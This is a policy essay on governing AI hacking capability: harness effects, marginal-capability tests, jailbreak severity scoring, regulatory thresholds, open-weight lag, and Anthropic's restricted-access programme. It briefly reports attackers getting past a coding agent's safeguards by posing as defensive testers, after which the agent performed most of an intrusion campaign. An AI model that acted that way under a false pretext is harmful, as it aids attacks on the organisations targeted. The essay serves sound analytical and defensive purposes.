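People who favour testing models can reply that a good harness helps a model reach its limit but doesn't raise the limit. The evidence for this is good when the models differ greatly. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The models' average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, but the harnesses' averages only from 42.9% to 45.2%. In every harness, GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, scored 21.3% or less, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4% or more.

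Longer tasks give similar results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 AI-research tasks under three harness settings, and the models ranked in the same order in each setting. On the software-security tasks in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), open-weight models succeeded so rarely that the researchers left them out of one analysis. The Zero Energy results, despite their caveats, also fit this view, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range and its successors always did.

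AgentFlow used Kimi K2.5, a public model, to find critical flaws in Chrome, a heavily tested browser. Kimi K2.5 may well have a lower limit than the leading models, though this result doesn't show how much more a leading model would have found in the same harness. Even so, a model's limit may not be reassuring, because a better harness can bring a public model up to the level an attacker needs.

Building a good harness takes skill, which may keep it out of reach of ordinary criminals. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker, but say governments worry mainly about state-backed groups and organised crime, which have the skill. They add that anyone can use a harness once somebody publishes it. The RAND challenges support this last point, because newer models solved them inside Claude Code, a ready-made harness.

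A developer's own test has a related weakness. Riegler and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound, because somebody with a better harness may exceed it after release. They concede that this strengthens the case for restricting access, since a developer that can't know what others will be able to do with its model has good reason to withhold it. They want developers to publish scores as lower bounds, with the harness and budget stated, and to do their most thorough testing before they publish a model's parameters.

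### What a new model adds

For a decision about release, the useful figure is often the model's marginal capability. Testers can calculate it by running the new model and the best public model on the same test, in the same harness *h* and with the same budget *b*:

M = S(new model, h, b) − S(best public model, h, b),

where S is the success rate. Suppose that Model A attacks outdated business software and Model B attacks a well-defended network. All the figures are invented.

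| | New model's score | Best public model's score | Margin on one attempt | Margin over ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 88% | 2 points | 0 points |
| Model B | 20% | 2% | 18 points | 71 points |

Model A's score is alarming, but attackers can already do nearly as well without it. Releasing Model B would give them an ability they hardly had before, even though it fails four times in five. The last column shows the difference between the new and public models in the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ for a success rate of *p*. For Model B's test, that chance is 89% with the new model and 18% with the public one. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts on one network often fail for the same reason, so the true difference over ten attempts would be smaller.

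Officials can't do the subtraction if they have tested only the new model. If the developer of Model A compares it with its own previous model, which scored 60%, it will report a gain of 30 points. The margin over a rival's public model is only 2 points, but nobody knows that without testing the rival's model. An agency therefore has to keep testing the whole field, and repeat the older tests whenever a better harness appears, because it may raise the public models' scores too. This takes a lot of work. Koc and colleagues needed 53,100 runs for their 12 models, five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort.

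Using one harness for both models sounds fair, but it can decide the result. The comparison by Koc and colleagues includes two leading models with almost the same average:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Astra's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | +4.3 points |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | −7.6 points |
| Each model's best | 65.3% | 65.3% | 0 points |

These are everyday tasks, and the margins for hacking may differ. Still, a regulator would conclude that Astra added something if they used only Pi, but nothing if they used only Claude Code. Attackers can choose whichever harness suits their model, so testers should also compare each model's best result at the same cost.

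The margin is also uninformative when a test is too easy. If the best public model scores 95%, no new model can beat it by more than 5 points, however much stronger it is. AISI's shortage of long hacking tasks therefore makes it harder to measure marginal capability as well as to estimate the trend.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a measure that uses the same idea. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates jailbreaks instead of models, from 0 (no concern) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

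- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many kinds of task and target it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and give the jailbreak the lowest rating. According to Riegler and colleagues, the gain is zero when a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help.

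Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have counted as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour would be the same, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The objection is that danger can grow while the ratings stay low. Log4Shell is an easy case, since the tools that lowered the rating also help defenders. Suppose instead that every public model could break into small hospitals' networks. A jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a new model would score zero, although hospitals would be in more danger than when only one model could do it. Small increases can also add up without any single release looking alarming. If the best public model scores 20% and each new model scores 5 percentage points above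 the last, the score reaches 70% after ten releases.

A zero can still correctly answer the narrower question of how much fixing one developer's jailbreak would help. If attackers have ten other models that do the same thing, the fix protects hardly anyone. Anthropic made a similar point about public models when it disputed the suspension of two of its own models in June. But the hospitals need to know the absolute level of ability. The scale was designed to help developers and governments judge particular jailbreaks, so somebody else has to track the total ability available to attackers.

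Anthropic also uses the baseline to decide what Claude Fable 5 may do. The model's filters are supposed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to treat searches those models can already do as low-risk. This makes the model more useful to defenders. It could also lead the filters to allow more searches as competitors' models improve, even if organisations are no better at repairing their software.

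### Fixed and moving thresholds

Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide which models to regulate. They can set a fixed threshold, or define the regulated category relative to the leading models so that it stays small.

The EU does some testing of individual developers and some tracking of the whole field. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, explains that the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models. A developer whose model exceeds the Act's compute threshold can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the leading ones. The European Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after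 an alert from its scientific panel.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires only an annual reassessment. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She proposes that Congress direct CAISI to write a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks, in consultation with companies, and to keep updating it.

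President Biden's 2023 executive order shows how such a definition might read. It covered models that were very good at certain dangerous tasks, such as automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets, or that someone could easily modify to become so. Adding safeguards didn't exempt a model. For reporting duties, however, the order used a compute threshold until officials wrote something better. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

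According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The performance standard would have stayed at the 2024 level however cheap such models became. The final version dropped that standard and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have covered a cheap but capable model.

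| Rule or proposal | Standard | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The most advanced models, with a presumption at 10²⁵ operations | With the field, and the Commission can amend the number |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Annual reassessment |
| SB 1047, early version | 10²⁶ operations, or equal performance to a 2024 model trained with that much | The performance standard stays at its 2024 level |
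| Maldonado's proposal | Capabilities relevant to the risk | CAISI updates it regularly |

A standard that rises with the field lets an agency with few staff concentrate on a handful of models, but it suits hacking less well. Once newer models have overtaken GPT-6 Astra, its developer could argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, although it could still do everything it did in September 2026. A fixed level of ability is a better basis for requiring safeguards, but a law could also include a rising standard, which is a better guide to which models officials should test first.

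None of these definitions deals properly with harnesses. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) noticed early on that the AI Act's rules refer to general-purpose "models", not to the systems or agents built with them. Under the Commission's guidance, somebody who modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Riegler and colleagues point out that a harness uses no training compute.

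Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do, often the people who put the harness together. The duty would apply to those who report capability figures or rely on them, such as evaluators and companies that build AI into products. It would make the figures more accurate, but it wouldn't restrain a criminal who builds a harness in private, so the researchers say that limits on access to models remain necessary.

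### An experiment that would settle it

To find out how much harnesses matter for hacking, researchers could test models of several sizes, including the best public ones and the strongest restricted ones, in every combination with several harnesses and token budgets. They would need to repeat each combination often enough to separate real differences from luck. At a given budget, they could then divide each score into parts:

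score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the harness + effect of the pairing + chance.

The pairing of model and harness matters because a harness that suits one model may hold another back. Engineers should therefore tune a harness for each model, with equal time and money for each. The researchers should also run every harness without its model to see how much the conventional tools find by themselves.

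The flaws in the final test must be new to the people and programs that tuned the harnesses. For example, *MetaVul* (2026), a system that searches for good flaw-detection harnesses, develops them on one set of flaws and evaluates them on another, using both the original model and models that played no part in the search. Riegler and colleagues suggest starting with versions of real software from before its makers fixed a known flaw, then moving on to new targets and reporting any flaws found to the makers.

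If the best public model in its best harness matched the restricted model, withholding the restricted one would protect few people, and officials would do better to work on defences. If the restricted model stayed well ahead in every harness and at every budget, testing it before release would be a good guide to the danger. Harnesses could also let public models match the restricted one against outdated business software but not against well-defended networks.

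## How long one developer's lead lasts

Suppose such an experiment found a restricted model that could do something no public model could do in any harness. Withholding it would protect people only until attackers got the same ability elsewhere. They might use a rival company's model, if they could get past its safeguards, or an open-weight model, which they could run without any. The time that a restriction gains is therefore

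G = min(t_rival, t_open) − t_release.

t_release is the date attackers could have started using the model if its developer had released it without restrictions. The other two are the dates they could first get an equal ability from a rival's model or an open-weight one. Defenders can replace a lot of old software if G is three years, but if it is only three weeks, the restriction may hurt them more by limiting their own access to the model than it helps them.

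### Rival companies

Judging by public dates, Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview lasted less than a month. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved comparable results in AISI's tests the same month. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* concludes that such hacking abilities may be emerging across the leading models, though it doesn't dismiss the risks Anthropic described.

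Public dates are only a rough guide to how long a lead lasts. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before announcing it, and the dates don't show when GPT-5.5 reached the same level inside OpenAI.

Browser attacks provide a second comparison. At the start of September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had chained several flaws to break out of a hardened browser. In late October, Anthropic said that an unreleased Claude model had done something similar to Chrome on a Mac, according to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. The user only had to load a web page for the exploit to escape the sandbox and open the Calculator app, a harmless way to prove that it could run programs. The two reports came less than two months apart, but both are company claims, and the targets may not have been equally difficult.

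Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and at least one already did. Restricting a single leading company therefore gains a few weeks, unless its rivals' safeguards hold. Restricting all the leading companies could gain time until open-weight models catch up.

### Open-weight models

AISI published its first estimate of that time in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It matched an open-weight model with the earlier closed model that had done about as well, then counted the months between their releases. It tested the models on 70 single-skill tasks, with five attempts at each, and a smaller set of cyber ranges.

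| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

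The larger uncertainty is that the method relies on past data. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before the jump in April, and AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump. Adding 4 to 7 months to April 2026 suggests they would do so between August and November, assuming other developers can copy a large advance as quickly as they copied smaller ones.

The open-weight models that catch up are also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

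### The Kimi K3 assessment

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American testing bodies released a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). It used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The ExploitBench average for the leading American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

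| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the browser component, so Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever reaching the last stage, where an attacker can take over the target. It is more worrying that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, because Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete that range only three months earlier. By July, four publicly released closed models had also completed it.

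Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, a standard 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten, and 35% to 93% for seven in ten. The testing bodies also calculated an overall cyber score for each model. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so its score is based on ExploitBench alone and has an unusually wide interval.

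The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from those models than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. The gap between what a criminal can get from Kimi K3 and from the American models may therefore be smaller than the gap in their abilities.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, interpret these results as evidence of a real but narrowing gap. The results show open-weight models improving quickly, but the leading closed models had just improved as well, and the assessment doesn't estimate the gap in months. It suggests that the lag depends on the target. An attacker trying to enter a small, weakly defended network had to wait about three months for an open-weight model that could sometimes do it, while one who needs a new browser exploit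 would have to wait longer.

### When a delay is long enough

Whether a few months are useful depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a developer's model learns to break into a common type of hospital network. The developer keeps the model private and warns operators at once, and an open-weight model gains the same ability L months later. An operator that needs P months to repair its systems is then exposed for

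max(0, P − L) months,

compared with P months if attackers had been able to use the first model immediately.

| Lag | Operator that patches in 3 months | Operator that patches in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | Exposed for 3 months | Exposed for 12 months |
| 2 months | Exposed for 1 month | Exposed for 10 months |
| 6 months | Ready 3 months early | Exposed for 6 months |
| 18 months | Ready 15 months early | Ready 6 months early |

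If the lag is 2 months, neither operator is ready in time. If it is 6 months, only the fast one is ready, and if it is 18 months, both are.

A 6-month delay may still help the slow operator. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, halving the time it is exposed also halves the number of attacks it should expect. But if criminals attack every vulnerable hospital within weeks of getting the ability, the delay only postpones the damage. Cheap, automated attacks make this second pattern plausible, and in that case a slow operator gains little unless it also patches faster. Cutting its repair time from 12 months to 6 would protect it as much as lengthening the delay from 6 months to 12.

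The table also assumes that a repair exists on the first day. If the software's maker takes three months to write one, the fast operator finishes in month six, just as the open-weight model arrives.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

Defenders used such a delay in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of restricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

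In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

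Anthropic made its largest claim in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, because the survey behind the partners' figure covered only some of them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that only 33 organisations supplied data. Anthropic's estimate depends on the other partners having found flaws at a similar rate, but those with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

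There are several counts of how many flaws developers have repaired, and they cover different sets of software.

| Count | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May: serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| Anthropic, October: partner survey plus its own scanning | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 (7%) |
| VulnCheck, November: entries published in Anthropic's ledger | 7,349 | 217 (3%) |
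| Anthropic, late November: flaws in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

The 7% is probably too low. Todd points out in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The late November figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

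The ledger count is the main outside check. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compares the ledger's 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings that Anthropic reports and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic hadn't yet published most of those findings, and maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't heard about. The ledger is also incomplete. In September it listed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). But the trend supports his complaint. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to the total and only 15 fixes to the ledger.

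In its May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that reviewers, nearly always from one of six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Claude had rated serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers of the widely used download tool curl rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

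In the Schneier on Security post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a sound reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. On Schneier's second point, AISI's ranges showed that Mythos was better than earlier models at carrying out attacks, but they didn't test how many flaws it could find.

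By every count, repairs are far behind discoveries. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that had already been patched. Some volunteer maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code worked faster, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Restricted access helped with some important software, including Firefox, but many open-source projects were short of people to check and repair flaws. A longer lead would have helped those projects only if they had also received more help with repairs.

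In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). From January 2027, it also plans to give software makers 30 days to repair a serious flaw before it publishes the details, instead of the industry's usual 90. The shorter deadline encourages faster repairs, which makes sense when other models may soon find the same flaw. But if overworked maintainers miss the deadline, Anthropic will publish details of flaws they haven't yet repaired.

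### Who should get access first

The argument for giving large technology companies access first is that their fixes also protect their customers. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits, whether or not it has ever used an AI model. Giving a hospital the same access protects only that hospital. Each additional organisation with access also adds some risk, so a developer that wants the most protection for the least risk will begin with the makers of widely used software.

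Critics object that this gives the best-connected organisations an advantage. In May Anthropic began letting partners share their findings with others at risk, but TNW's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* argued that this extended the imbalance instead of ending it, because outsiders still had no direct access. An update from Microsoft also doesn't fix a hospital's badly configured server or flaws in a program that only a few hospitals use.

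Anthropic partly addressed this objection on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access. According to Todd, the lowest level is open to regional hospitals, municipal utilities, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws. The highest is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the American government vet their applications together.

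The levels differ in what they allow. Anthropic ran 50 trials of multi-stage attacks at each of the two lower levels. Its safeguards blocked 46 at the lowest level and none at the middle level, where the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. A small hospital can therefore get help analysing flaws without receiving a complete attack tool. But by AISI's estimate of the lag, small organisations had already lost most or all of their head start when the new programme opened, six months after Glasswing.

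### Whether short lags make restrictions pointless

These figures give skeptics of limits on individual firms a strong case. Rival companies catch up within weeks and open-weight models within months, while a restriction immediately denies the model to thousands of legitimate defenders. These skeptics conclude that governments should focus on repairs and recovery.

Supporters of restrictions reply that a lead of months is valuable to anyone who can patch within three months. They are right about fast operators and the makers of major software. The doubters are right that restricting one company alone achieves little, but that doesn't count against applying the same restriction to every company whose model reaches the same level of capability.

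Their second reply is that the open-weight lag depends on companies' decisions to publish their models' parameters, which a government can try to influence. AISI has suggested safety measures at several stages, including a model's training, outside audits and control over access. Testing before publication is also feasible, since two governments assessed Kimi K3 between its launch as a service and the planned release of its parameters. Whether they had the jurisdiction to make a Chinese company wait is a separate question. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps even in how Europe's AI Act and its Code of Practice deal with open-weight models.

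Preventing publication also has drawbacks. Open-weight models are cheap, run privately and allow research that needs access to the parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski add that they matter to governments because nobody can withdraw them once they are published. In June 2026, by contrast, an American export order led Anthropic to disable two closed models worldwide, and allied governments lost access without warning. The irreversibility that makes publication dangerous therefore also makes it valuable to countries with no leading developer of their own, and to small defenders outside the restricted programmes.

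Delaying the publication of an open-weight model helps most when the model is far better at attacking computer systems than every other open-weight model, and does almost nothing once an equally capable open-weight model is public.

### What records of real attacks could show

Tests can show when an open-weight model gains an ability, but not when criminals start using it. Some attackers have used closed models instead. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got past the safeguards on Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The group therefore didn't have to wait for an open-weight model with the same abilities.

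To find out how typical this is, investigators would need to record four things about each attack:

- whether the attackers used a closed or an open-weight model, and how they got past any safeguards
- when closed and open-weight models first had the ability used in the attack
- whether the attackers used a new flaw or one that already had a fix, and how long the fix had been available
- whether the victim, or the maker of its software, had received early access to a stronger model

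If a type of attack became common only after an open-weight model could perform it, restrictions on closed models had probably delayed it. If it spread soon after a closed model's release, safeguards at the leading companies would matter more than how long open-weight models take to catch up. If most victims had not installed fixes that were a year old, restricting models would not have helped them much.

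The existing data can't distinguish between these possibilities. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and Garrity takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But defenders found those flaws first, and a successful head start would also produce a low rate of exploitation. It would be more useful to count the flaws that attackers found first and check whether they became more common after each major open-weight release.

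Reports from AI companies will also be biased towards closed models, because nobody keeps logs of an open-weight model running on a criminal's computer. Investigators would have to look for traces in the victims' networks, and victims often have good commercial reasons to keep those private.

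## What each approach gives developers reason to do

A head start helps defenders only if the developer gives up some of what it could earn by releasing immediately. Suppose two developers have each built a model that is very good at hacking. Each can release its model now or delay release to build better safeguards. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Harm to outsiders |
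|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Only A delays | −10 | +5 | 18 |
| Only B delays | +5 | −10 | 18 |
| Both delay | −2 | −2 | 4 |

If B releases, A gets 0 by releasing and loses 10 by delaying. If B delays, A gains 5 by releasing and loses 2 by delaying. A does better by releasing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore release, and outsiders suffer a harm of 20.

Voluntary testing doesn't change this. A test might show A that its model is dangerous, but the harm falls on hospitals and other outsiders, so A's gains and losses stay the same. A private promise to delay would also be fragile, because each developer would gain by breaking it. Neither has a selfish reason to make the promise, because they each do better if both release than if both delay.

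A rule that binds both developers removes the risk of delaying alone. Each loses 2 instead of 10, and the harm to outsiders falls by 16. The expected penalty for releasing early would have to exceed 10 to make delay the better choice whatever the rival does.

Developers may also care about the harm. Suppose each counts all of it as its own loss. If its rival releases, a developer's total loss is 20 if it also releases and 28 if it delays. If its rival delays, the loss is 13 if it releases and 6 if it delays. Even a conscientious developer would therefore delay only if it expected its rival to do the same. This assumes that one release does nearly as much harm as two. If a single release did 8 in harm instead of 18, the conscientious developer would delay even if it expected its rival to release.

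### Company policies that depend on rivals

Three leading developers have put similar conditions in their safety policies. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

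This wording appears to be current. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November don't include a new version.

Anthropic changed its policy more thoroughly. It had previously committed to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, makes two main commitments that depend on competitors:

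- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all its relevant competitors can make such a case for their models, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.

Neither commitment covers the case where Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one serious rival is careless. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. A model could be good enough to hack into hospitals without meeting that definition. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

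Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The company reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also judge its protections against model theft adequate because they match those for similar models elsewhere.

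The companies give nearly the same reason for these conditions. Google DeepMind (2025) calls security a collective-action problem, because one developer's precautions are worth much less to society if others don't take them. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

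Critics reply that such clauses themselves let the least careful developer set the standard. OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is a real limit, but if the rival's standard is very low, OpenAI's could be only slightly higher. The company also decides for itself whether the conditions are met. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, which makes it a weak commitment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement.

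The dispute over Anthropic's change is partly about what the company had promised before. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who pushed for the change argues that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if competitors didn't make similar commitments. The author accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post answered that the old text was plainly unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

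The commenter has a good point about accountability, because outsiders can check whether a company kept an unconditional promise but can seldom check whether it had a "significant lead". The companies also have a good point about effectiveness, because one developer's restraint protects few people if an equally capable model is already on sale.

### Incentives when officials judge each developer

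Under firm-specific oversight, a bad test result costs the developer money, so a developer that runs its own tests has a reason not to test too hard. It could use a basic harness or a small token budget and still report the score truthfully. Larger budgets raised scores on AISI's ranges, so the choice of budget could determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

This is conjecture about motives, and I-know-it-when-I-see-it standards would make it hard to prove.

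A developer can have honest reasons for making a standard vaguer. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a specific figure from its policy, 1% of computing power for elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities), and instead required its testers to match the effort expected of potential attackers, explaining that specific methods go out of date. The new requirement may demand more work, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has met it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than it does in its own risk assessments, and concludes that its tests should be conservative.

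There is better evidence that thresholds discourage candour. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification for the 2026 rewrite was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is evidence of the incentive, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ever held back a declaration.

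In September 2026, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. The declaration required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. A company might be less willing to declare that its best model had reached a threshold if doing so would keep the model off the market for a year.

A company that writes its own thresholds can move them. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research so that it would no longer count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define. That reason is plausible, but an outsider can't rule out that the company preferred a threshold it was less likely to cross. Thresholds set in law would be harder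 for one company to move, although it could still keep its revenue or computing just below them.

Rules that apply at release also make internal use less burdensome than release. Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. That makes sense for misuse by customers, but the model that drove the Hugging Face break-in was internal. A developer could use an untested model to speed up its own research and gain a commercial advantage without selling the model. A release rule might make companies keep their models internal for longer than they already do, but this is conjecture.

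In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would reduce this incentive. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new leading model or using one internally. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model.

Developers also have a reason to shape rules so that they burden rivals more. Amodei's proposed law would apply to Anthropic and exempt smaller companies, so it isn't a simple case of this. But he would combine it with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres, which would burden Chinese competitors. He defends these measures on security grounds, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer supports a rule because of its effect on rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*,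 acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, or bending rules to suit the company they are meant to control.

Firm-specific oversight can also reward good conduct, because a developer that passes a respected test can advertise the result. Amodei calls this kind of competition a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build the strongest AI itself.

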